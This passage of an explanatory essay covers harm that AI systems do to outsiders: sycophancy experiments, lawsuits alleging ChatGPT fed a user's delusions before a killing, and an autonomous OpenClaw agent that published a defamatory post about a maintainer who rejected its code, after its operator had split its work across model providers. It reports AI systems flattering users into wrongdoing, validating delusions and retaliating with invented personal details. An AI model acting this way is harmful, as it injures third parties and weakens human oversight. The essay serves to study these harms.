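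One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where other readers had judged the poster to be at fault, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models approved in 51% of cases. The readers had seen the same one-sided account as the models, so the lack of the other person's version can't explain the difference.

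Another test used 6,560 statements about harmful acts, many of them towards other people, such as lying about when documents were sent. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved, the models approved in 47%. The median model gave only 1,432 such replies, so clear approval came to roughly a tenth of all replies. Some of the other replies may still have encouraged the user, because the researchers found that people often took a neutral reply as approval.

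Three experiments then measured the effect on users. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where other readers had judged the person to be wrong. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or sided with those readers. On seven-point scales, people who read the approving reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than the others did, and 1.45 points less willing to make amends, for instance by apologising. The second experiment used some of the same replies with 801 other people. Its effects were somewhat smaller, whether participants thought the reply came from an AI or a person.

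The third experiment is closer to ordinary use. Each of 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the AI either to take the participant's side or not to. Afterward, participants whose AI took their side were 1.04 points more convinced that they were right and 0.49 points, or about 10%, less willing to repair the relationship.

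The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted some fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. This analysis was exploratory, but the other person would notice a missing apology.

Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. In the earlier model of externalities, a user who notices only half the harm he causes acts like someone who cares half as much about it. An assistant that leaves the sister out of its answer could therefore make a brother who cares a great deal about her act as if he cared less. He may also teach it to leave her out again, since participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the AI that gave them.

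### How well the finding holds up

Making amends isn't always right. Someone who has left a violent partner may owe no apology, and an assistant that urged one could do harm. The live conversations also didn't start from a judgment that the participant was wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. The experiments show that agreement makes people surer of themselves and less conciliatory. But the researchers measured only participants' intentions and letters, so finding out who that hurts would require asking the other people in the quarrels.

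The non-sycophantic AI disapproved of what participants had done, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from flattery making them less so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral AI as the comparison. In one study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider their perspective less. That weakens the idea that flattery turns people against each other, though blame and willingness to apologise aren't the same thing.

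Their longer study suggests a slower effect. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of three AIs every other day or used no AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The AIs kept no memory between sessions, so the study doesn't show what would happen with an assistant that did. In a separate test, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

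One experiment suggests that warning users about sycophantic AI does little to help the people they are in conflict with. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warning banners above the chat with 2,610 people discussing real conflicts. One banner cautioned that the AI might validate users even when they were wrong, and another added that this had harmed people's relationships. Both made users trust the AI a little less, but neither reliably changed how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. All participants used a sycophantic AI, so the experiment doesn't repeat Cheng's comparison.

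The live conversations and the label experiment both used a modified GPT-4o, which is old by now. Its age matters less for the effect on users than for the approval rates, because the researchers told the AI how to behave. A flattering reply from a 2026 model would probably affect people in much the same way, but Cheng's 51% doesn't show whether such a model flatters as often. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) usefully tests the same four versions of an AI, from objective to strongly sycophantic, both on benchmarks and with users. However, its users discuss contested opinions and get feedback on their writing, so it doesn't measure how they treat anyone they have quarrelled with.

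### The estate of Suzanne Adams

For ethical reasons, none of these experiments involved a user who was seriously ill or dangerous. The allegations of severe harm come from lawsuits. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* reported 30 new suits, in addition to more than 40 earlier ones against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Many plaintiffs are users or their families. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* describes a group of suits in San Francisco in which several families allege that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's suicide. Fewer suits concern people who had no part in the chats but were harmed by a user.

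In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Legal Newsline, the executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court. That complaint alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". About three weeks later, in December 2025, Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit in federal court. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy, that his mother was spying on him and that she had tried to kill him. It also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users.

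OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because the state court was already dealing with the same events. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court dismiss or pause a suit in some cases of this kind. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He wrote that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and harm to third parties was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's death by encouraging delusions and self-harm.

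The ruling let the two suits proceed in parallel. It did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death, whether the allegations were true, or whether OpenAI was liable.

Even if the allegations are true, it isn't clear how much of this behaviour ChatGPT learned from users. The April 2025 update can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI withdrew it months before the deaths. Other users' ratings may have made the model more agreeable in general. Soelberg's own messages may have led it to affirm his beliefs, within long conversations or through memory. Or OpenAI may have designed it to go along with people, as his estate claims. Giving a fresh copy of the model only his last messages, as in the test described earlier, could show how much his own history contributed.

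### Doe v. OpenAI

In a second case, the plaintiff was alive and had asked for help. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* describes the complaint of a woman who sued as Jane Doe in San Francisco in 2026. She alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were pursuing him. When people close to him asked him to see a mental health professional, he consulted GPT-4o, which allegedly told him he was "a level 10 in sanity".

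According to the complaint, he also used ChatGPT to write reports in clinical language that described Doe as abusive and psychologically defective, and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for dangerous activity and deactivated it in August 2025, but an employee restored it the next day. Doe reported him to OpenAI that November. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised to act and did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

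These are one side's claims, and they describe several kinds of conduct. Writing defamatory reports at a user's request is closer to misuse of a tool than to learned behavior. Reassuring a deluded man about his sanity could result from the model learning to agree, either from other people's ratings or from its long conversations with him. OpenAI's staff decided to restore his account, which had nothing to do with learning.

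Doe's legal theories are similar. She argues that GPT-4o was defective because OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety, and that OpenAI failed to warn people of the danger. She also claims negligent entrustment, which traditionally covers acts such as lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. This theory depends only on OpenAI having known who was using ChatGPT, not on how ChatGPT came to behave as it did. She wants damages and a court order. Among other things, the order would stop ChatGPT from producing clinical-style analyses of identifiable people, which would protect outsiders directly, whatever its users wanted.

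### Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University

According to the authorities, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. They say she then killed herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for gun violence, and the company had closed it. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

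Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026. Another 30 people sued later, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs mainly allege that OpenAI knew enough to call the police and didn't. They say its investigators considered the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The newer complaints also allege that the public relations team, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

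OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and said public relations played no part in such decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The company has also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that courts in British Columbia are "best suited" to questions about local policing, mental health care and firearms rules. OpenAI added that the witnesses and records are there.

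The plaintiff in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation into the company over the attack.

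Both cases include claims that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the attacker, but they rest largely on OpenAI's failure to warn anyone. They are therefore better tests of what a maker owes to outsiders than of behavior a chatbot learned from its users. A company could have the same duty to report a threat even if its chatbot had learned nothing from users and had answered every message properly.

### Whether a maker owes care to a stranger

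To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and harmed her by breaching it. A company plainly owes its customers some care, but someone who has never used its product may have to show that it owed her any. American courts are also generally reluctant to make one party responsible for preventing another's crimes. Statutes on defective products offer a different route, which a later section covers.

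OpenAI's legal duty depends largely on whether the plaintiff is suing over something ChatGPT did or something OpenAI failed to do. If a product makes its user more dangerous, a court can ask whether the maker took reasonable care in designing it, just as it would if a car's brakes failed and the car hit a pedestrian. If the maker only learns that a user is dangerous, it usually has no legal duty to act unless there is some special relationship. Adams's estate and Doe rely heavily on claims about what ChatGPT did. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely more on claims about what OpenAI failed to do, so they have more need to compare OpenAI to a therapist.

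Foreseeability matters to both, because a maker can hardly take precautions against a danger that nobody could have expected. OpenAI uses this argument in the Florida case, but it would be harder to sustain against Doe if she proves that the company had flagged the man's account and that she had reported him by name. OpenAI also wrote in May 2025 that its withdrawn model had fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Plaintiffs could cite this as evidence that the company knew an agreeable chatbot might put people at risk, though a court might still find such general knowledge too vague to make an attack by a particular person foreseeable.

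A user's crime also complicates causation. Someone who decides to kill is normally responsible for the death, and courts often treat that decision as breaking the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the harm. The chain may survive if the crime is the danger that made the earlier act careless. For example, a person who gives a weapon to someone he knows to be violent can't easily defend himself by saying the violence was someone else's choice. Plaintiffs will make the same argument about a chatbot that confirmed a paranoid man's suspicions about his mother. They would still have to prove that the chatbot made a difference, and a man with severe delusions might have become violent without it. Cheng's experiments are limited evidence on this point because they show that one conversation changes people's stated willingness to apologise, not that many conversations cause a killing.

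The comparison with therapists comes from a California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which can mean warning them or calling the police. California later passed a law limiting therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

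On 18 November 2026, OpenAI argued in the Tumbler Ridge litigation that courts should not hold it to the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats of violence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

Treating a chatbot company as a therapist could be a mistake. A therapist knows a limited number of patients and is trained to judge whether they mean what they say. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by April 2025. If one in a million were planning serious violence, that would be 500 people. A detection system that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would produce about 500,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for each real case even if it missed none. Reporting everyone it flagged would expose many novelists, worried parents and people in distress to the police, and might discourage some people from seeking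 help.

This objection is weaker once a person has read the chats. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that trained investigators had reviewed the account and wanted to call the police, and Doe alleges that an employee examined her former boyfriend's account before restoring it. A narrow duty could begin with such a review. It would resemble the German rule for search suggestions, under which Google does not have to check every suggestion in advance but must act once it knows of a problem. OpenAI already says it notifies the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk to others, so the dispute is partly about whether a court can enforce something like the company's own standard.

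Doe's case would fit such a duty best, since by her account OpenAI's own records named her as a target. It is less clear that the Tumbler Ridge chats identified particular victims. It also isn't settled that California law would govern a shooting in Canada, which is one reason the argument over where to hear the suits matters.

A duty to warn would do little about sycophancy. A company could comply by watching for threats and calling the police while still training its assistant to agree with people. The duty wouldn't help the man's sister, because nobody has threatened her. She has only lost an apology, and the company would have no reason to read the chat in which that happened.

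## Agents that act on a personality their owner wrote

An agent can write to a man's sister itself, rather than only advising him about her as a chatbot does. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer who had turned down its work.

The programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, free software that runs on its owner's computer and can act without waiting for a request. Krebs on Security (2026) dates its release to November 2025 and describes it as most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including email, calendar and chat apps. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reports that by 30 January 2026 more than 114,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

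### How the agent runs

A session starts when somebody sends the agent a message or a timer goes off. OpenClaw combines the new message with the text of the agent's files and sends everything to a language model, which may run on a company's servers or on the owner's machine. The model replies with a message or a command, such as one to search a website or publish a page. OpenClaw carries out the command, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model issues no more commands.

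The model's weights do not change, so anything that carries over to the next session has to be in a file. OpenClaw's default instructions have the agent read its personality file, a file about its user, and its notes from today and yesterday before it responds to anyone. If it noted on Wednesday that a stranger had treated it unfairly, that note would be among the first things it read on Thursday. OpenClaw recommends loading the agent's long-term memory only in private sessions with the owner, but the personality file also applies when the agent deals with strangers.

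### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first in a series of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, he explains that AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. The project therefore required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for each contribution.

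On 10 February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Rathbun (2026) reported in *First Open Source Contribution* that its first attempt replaced one function in all 52 places it occurred and failed the project's automated checks almost immediately. A narrower version changed three places and, by the agent's own measurements, cut the operation's running time by 36%.

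Shambaugh closed the request, commenting that the task was for human contributors. The project had labelled it a good first task for newcomers. He later said the code was also below standard and that he would have rejected it from anyone, but in his closing comment, as the agent quoted it, he gave only the first reason.

The agent then looked up Shambaugh's record and found that matplotlib had accepted at least seven speed improvements from him, including one of 25%. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice. Shambaugh says it also searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent published the post on its own website on 11 February and linked to it beneath the closed request. Shambaugh's own speed improvements were irrelevant to the refusal, because the task was reserved for learners.

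By the agent's account, all this took two hours. In *Two Hours of War*, the agent listed the lessons it had drawn, including that a contributor's history can serve as a weapon, and said it planned to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights" (Rathbun, 2026). It soon published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

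Shambaugh estimates in The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side. Commenters were more likely to do so when someone had linked to the agent's post instead of his reply. He also worries that a future employer's AI will find the post when it screens his job application. He was unusually well prepared, since he recognised the author as an agent at once and had the time and knowledge to publish a rebuttal the next day. Even so, the news site Ars Technica then published an article containing made-up quotations attributed to him, which its reporter's AI tool had generated, and later retracted the article.

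### The operator's account

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had run it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept their personal data from leaking. This setup did not protect other people, because the agent needed internet access to do its job.

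The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, to check on a schedule for comments about its work, and to blog frequently. When it reported a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They say that after the agent told them about the negative reaction, they wrote only that it should act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology to Shambaugh, which begins with "if", and notes that they never clearly explained why they left the agent running for six days.

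### Whether a person prompted it

GitHub's activity records are the best independent evidence. Shambaugh's third post on The Shamblog reports that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that it published the attack 8 hours in. A person could hardly have kept up that activity by hand, so the records are good evidence against a human pretending to be an agent. They are very little evidence against a human giving an agent orders, because a one-line message from the operator telling it to hit back would have left the same record on GitHub.

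Other evidence bears more directly on whether the operator gave such an order. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to stir up trouble. But nobody can verify the operator's account, and they had six days to prepare it. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, so people could make money from the attention, though Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists launched it.

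In his last post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Others are more cautious. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own but pointed out that an owner could easily prompt one to do it. In the title of its *Report 6894* (2026) entry, the AI Incident Database writes that the agent "allegedly" published the post.

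The agent commented that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers only after the attack. This is weak support for the operator, because in the same comment the agent claimed that it had deployed itself. Transcripts of the agent's sessions would be much better evidence. Current versions of OpenClaw store them on the machine that runs the agent, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond the GitHub activity.

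### Who wrote the file

The operator also published the personality file. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to hold strong opinions, refuse to back down when it is right, and champion free speech. It forbids obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information, and allows everything else. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and no instructions to harm anyone.

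The operator says they don't know when the rules about backing down and free speech entered the file. They may have written the rules and forgotten, or they may be playing down their part. The agent may also have added them, since the default file includes an invitation to edit it. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up ideas there. Shambaugh thinks the operator supplied several lines and the agent edited and added others.

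Some of the wording may also have come from OpenClaw. Much of the file closely matches the ready-made rewriting prompt in its personality guide, as the guide stood in May 2026. Both ban the same three opening phrases, ask for one-sentence answers where possible and give the same examples of well-placed swearing. If the prompt was already available in February, the operator could have pasted it in and got most of the file's tone in one step, rather than through gradual drift.

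The two rules that the operator can't date are not in that prompt, and both show slight signs that a person wrote them. The free speech rule misspells "amendment". In the copy on The Shamblog, the rule about backing down has curly apostrophes, while the rest of the file has straight ones. Shambaugh noticed the same difference between the operator's statement and the agent's posts, and inferred that the operator had used a word processor. However, the agent could have copied either rule from a web page. A dated history of the file would show when each line appeared, but the operator released only one version.

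### How much the file mattered

The operator's other instructions may have contributed to the attack as much as the personality file did. An agent that blogs often, answers its critics and doesn't ask first can publish something hurtful after a single bad judgment. A July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's default personality file, *SOUL.md*, includes an instruction to be careful with anything public, which Rathbun's file lacks. The more recent default in OpenClaw's documentation instructs the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. This operator had asked for blog posts, so even that rule might not have stopped the attack.

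Agents with friendly instructions can also bother strangers. AI Village is a project that lets AI agents pursue goals in public. According to Willison, its agents spammed well-known programmers with "acts of kindness" in December 2025, wasting their time.

Researchers could separate these causes by giving an agent the same rejected contribution many times. Some runs would use the default personality file and others Rathbun's, with and without the orders to blog and not to ask. Comparing the number of attacks in each group would show what each instruction contributed. Researchers could then add a memory of earlier rejections to test whether it makes attacks more likely. They would need to repeat the test on several models, because the operator switched between models and has not said which one wrote the post.

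A specific ban worked best in the cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues, so another condition to test is a rule against publishing anything about a named person. It might work better than a general rule against being obnoxious.

### Who could answer for the post

The operator is the most obvious person to hold responsible. Shambaugh could argue that the operator set up the website, ordered the blog posts, gave the agent a combative personality and told it not to consult them. If the attack was unprompted, the operator could reply that they never wrote, read or approved it. As with Google's search suggestions in Germany, that defense is weaker for the days after the attack, when the operator knew about the reaction and left the post online.

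In a GitHub comment, the agent argued that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. This is wrong, since the operator could have switched the agent off or taken down the post.

Shambaugh would also have to show that the post was unlawful. American defamation law generally requires a false statement of fact, and a court might treat the remarks about his insecurity as opinion. The invented details would probably give him a better case.

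OpenClaw's developers wrote a program that can publish without anyone's approval, and in its default file they invite the agent to rewrite that file. They could answer that the owner chose to give the agent those powers, but this would be less convincing if the offending lines came from a prompt they had recommended. They also had no practical way to stop this agent, because they don't run their users' copies. Shambaugh wrote that the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

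The operator deliberately switched between providers so that each company whose models the agent used saw only part of what it was doing. The company whose model wrote the attack might have seen only a request for a blog post about a dispute over code. Shambaugh believes ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such an attack. But OpenClaw is not a model and can run on commercial ones, so he can't rule out that a major company's model wrote it. A company that finds out about abuse can close the customer's account, but it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

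GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its website, so it could have removed the post without knowing who the operator was. American law generally protects hosts from claims over what other people publish, which leaves them little legal reason to act. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but later asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record. Removing an account or post can also destroy the evidence of who did what. The agent's activity on GitHub has since stopped.

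### Suing someone without a name

The arguments about the operator's fault are of little use until someone identifies the operator. A court can't order an unknown person to pay damages, and the injured person can't ask an unknown operator what they told the agent.

In the United States, a claimant can usually sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a host to hand over account records. Because the law also protects anonymous speech, courts often ask the claimant to show first that the claim has substance. The records may lead only to a disposable email address and a rented machine, in which case the claimant has to request records from another company. Few people would pay for this over one blog post. A claimant also needs evidence of fault, and the best evidence is in logs that belong to the person they are trying to find.

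Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. This protected the operator, who might have been innocent of the worst accusation, but it also meant they faced no public consequences under their own name.

An operator who expects to stay anonymous also has less reason to read a post before the agent publishes it, because they have little to fear from lawsuits or loss of reputation.

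### Identifiers for agents

One proposed remedy is to give each AI system an ID that people who deal with it can check. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which links a plane to its maintenance and accident history. The ID would contain a unique string and attributes such as the system's safety documentation, the organisation running it and any previous incidents. Different people could see different attributes. The user's identity might be included only in high-stakes settings and be visible only to government authorities.

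The ID also has to be hard to fake. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks. Encrypted connections help stop someone from altering an ID on its way to the recipient, and digital signatures help stop someone from inventing one and attributing it to a trusted issuer. Stopping someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different system requires a technical link between the ID and the system's output, for which standards already exist.

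If GitHub had required agents' accounts to have an ID, with an independent issuer holding the operator's name, Shambaugh could have quoted the ID in a complaint to the issuer within hours. If he sued, a court could have ordered the issuer to reveal the name. But Rathbun would have been a difficult case for the ID system. The proposal's simplest definition of an AI system is roughly one chat session with one user, whereas Rathbun ran for days, switched models and kept its identity in its files. An attribute warning of jailbreaks in the system's instructions would not have applied, because the file didn't contain any.

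The bigger difficulty is that the operator ran the agent personally. A company that runs a system for its customers can issue the IDs and has some reason to be honest, but an operator acting alone would be vouching for themselves. Sites could put pressure on such operators by limiting what agents without IDs can do. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest slowing these agents' access to payment services. However, they recommend only limited trials and think that systems without IDs should still be able to use services.

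The main objection to IDs is that they threaten privacy. An agent with access to someone's email and calendar may book medical appointments, contact a union or research a political cause. If all these actions carry the same ID, anyone who can link it to a name learns a great deal about that person. Limiting who can see the name reduces the danger, but Chan and colleagues accept that a data breach could expose IDs and that anyone who obtains a user's identity could pass it on. A government with access to the register could use it against critics as easily as against harassers.

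The people most determined to misuse agents are the least likely to register them honestly. They could run an unregistered agent through an ordinary account and pass it off as a person. Some humans also pose as bots, and Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that they produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

IDs would therefore be most useful against careless operators. If Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, they were careless but had no plan to hurt anyone and no obvious reason to avoid registering. An issuer that held the operator's name and released it only under a court order would have given Shambaugh someone to sue, while keeping the name from commenters who wanted revenge. Shambaugh would still have had to prove what the operator told the agent, so the issuer or the site would also need to require operators to keep their agents' logs.

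## Harm spread thinly over many people

If a system learns something that slightly raises the risk of injury for a very large number of people, it will injure some of them, but it may be impossible to tell which ones. These victims may never know what harmed them, whereas Scott Shambaugh knew which post had attacked him and which agent had published it.

Suppose a million cars each meet ten pedestrians a day, and each meeting carries a 1 in 100 million risk of injury. These invented figures give 3.65 billion meetings and about 36.5 injuries a year. If the cars then learn from their drivers to leave slightly less room, and the risk rises to 1.1 in 100 million, injuries increase by about 3.7 a year, to about 40.2.

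In civil courts, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. If these rates are the only evidence, the chance that the learned change caused a particular injury is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, so all 40 or so claims would fail, including those of the three or four people who would not have been hurt under the old setting.

More generally, if a change multiplies the risk by *r*, the chance that it caused a given injury is (r − 1)/r, which exceeds 50% only when *r* is above 2. A change that raised the risk to 1.9 in 100 million would injure almost 33 more people a year, and every claim would still fail. As a later section explains, a claimant with records of her own accident is in a better position, because a log may show that the car would have stopped in time at its factory setting.

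The extra injuries are also hard to detect in the yearly total. If about 36.5 injuries a year is normal, chance alone will often move the total up or down by six, which is more than the change adds. Even someone who knew the old rate exactly would need about 11 years of records before the increase reached two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With ten million cars, it would take a little over a year. The makers with the largest fleets are therefore the most likely to be able to detect such a change, and they also hold the data.

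### How an app picks a residential street

Researchers have tried to measure the thinly spread harm from navigation apps. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* (Metz, 2022) describes how Waze infers traffic conditions from its users' phones and suggests the fastest routes. Drivers' speeds determine which routes the app suggests, drivers who follow the suggestions change the traffic, and their phones report the new speeds. Google has owned Waze since 2013 and uses its technology in Google Maps.

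The makers of the navigation apps chose to look for fast routes, so drivers did not teach the apps to prefer side streets. But drivers' data determines which streets look fast on a given morning. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) points out that collecting data from drivers works only if a great many people use the app, and that popularity also fills side streets with cars. A resident's lost sleep has no effect on the speeds that the phones report.

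Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour can take either a highway or a road through a village. The highway takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars an hour that use it, and the village road always takes 15 minutes. If the drivers don't know about the village road, they all spend 20 minutes on the highway. An app that offers each driver the fastest route sends cars through the village until 500 drivers an hour use each route and both routes take 15 minutes. This saves the drivers a total of 5,000 minutes an hour, but adds 500 cars an hour to the village's traffic.

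Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the cars bother the villagers. If each car is as bad for them as 10 minutes of delay is for a driver, they lose exactly as much as the drivers gain. The best outcome would then be 250 cars an hour through the village, half as many as the app sends.

Drivers also delay one another. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) treats congestion as an externality and explains that drivers who each choose their own fastest route do not minimise overall congestion. In the example, every car that leaves the highway speeds up those that stay, so an app that minimised the drivers' total travel time would send 750 cars through the village, making the villagers worse off.

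### Evidence on traffic, noise and crashes

Residents have complained about navigation apps for years. In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) found 90 separate news stories from 2010 to 2023 that blamed navigation technology for local problems, most of them from Britain and the United States. Congestion came up in 34 stories, heavy lorries on unsuitable roads in 21, accidents in 9, and noise or air pollution in 8. These figures count news reports and don't measure how often the apps caused the problems. The study excluded stories about shortcut traffic that didn't mention navigation technology, so it can't show how much of that traffic has other causes.

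Traffic counts seemed to offer stronger evidence. Metz cited official estimates that traffic on Britain's minor roads grew by 26% between 2010 and 2019, compared with 12% on major roads. He considered other explanations, including delivery vans, but vans made up only 15% of traffic on urban minor roads. He concluded that navigation apps were probably the main cause, because they show everyone shortcuts that only local people used to know.

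At the end of September 2022, the Department for Transport withdrew the figure and cut its estimate of minor-road growth to just under 10%, according to TransportXtra's *Curiosity, honesty and a willingness to change your mind*. The Independent's *Department for Transport data used for low-traffic schemes revised down* reports that the department had also published a rise of almost 60% for London's minor roads, where a review found no increase. Apps may still have moved traffic onto particular streets, but most of the national growth that Metz was trying to explain had not happened. The remaining growth is smaller than the growth he gave for major roads.

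The most detailed simulation suggests that apps mostly push traffic the other way. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, modelled the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services and raised the share of drivers following them from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers took an imperfect version of the fastest route, to reflect their limited knowledge of the roads.

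When everyone followed an app, drivers used 4% to 14% fewer road segments in heavy traffic than when nobody did, depending on the city and the app. Traffic moved towards highways and main roads, which make up about 6% of the network. These roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome. In the model, noise followed almost the same pattern as emissions, so people living beside main roads would have had more of both.

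This doesn't refute the complaints of people who live on side streets, because a city's average can fall while one street beside a busy junction gets much worse. Cornacchia and colleagues also asked the services for routes based on typical traffic, not live conditions, so they couldn't capture how an app responds to a sudden jam. They couldn't include Waze, the app that residents often complain about. Other studies they review found traffic moving from highways to local streets.

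The apps also have benefits. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation in which the company's routing cut average travel time in Salt Lake City by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. In their own simulation of Milan in heavy traffic, universal use of Google Maps or TomTom cut emissions by 19% to 22%. But in Rome, where the apps sent more cars onto roads that were already full, most services eventually raised emissions, by as much as 9%. Metz thinks the predicted arrival time is probably an important benefit too, because drivers seem to mind uncertainty more than slowness. None of these benefits depends on drivers caring about the people along the route, although those people also benefit from cleaner air.

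Evidence about crashes is much weaker. Segarra's *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (2018) reported that residents of one of the steepest streets in Los Angeles blamed apps for accidents there. The city's transport department was less sure about the apps' effect on traffic, and its spokesman told WVTF's *The Road Less Traveled* (2016) that he couldn't name a single reason for the growth in drivers cutting through neighbourhoods.

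Schade and colleagues quote a newspaper's figure that pedestrians in London are 17% more likely to be killed or seriously injured per vehicle mile on minor roads than on major ones. If that average applied to diverted cars, moving a mile of driving from a major road to a side street would raise the expected harm to pedestrians by 17%. The apps' effect on safety would then depend on whether they moved traffic onto side streets or off them, and the evidence on that conflicts. Neither the news stories nor the simulation compares crashes on a street before and after apps began routing drivers along it.

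### Acting on the system from outside

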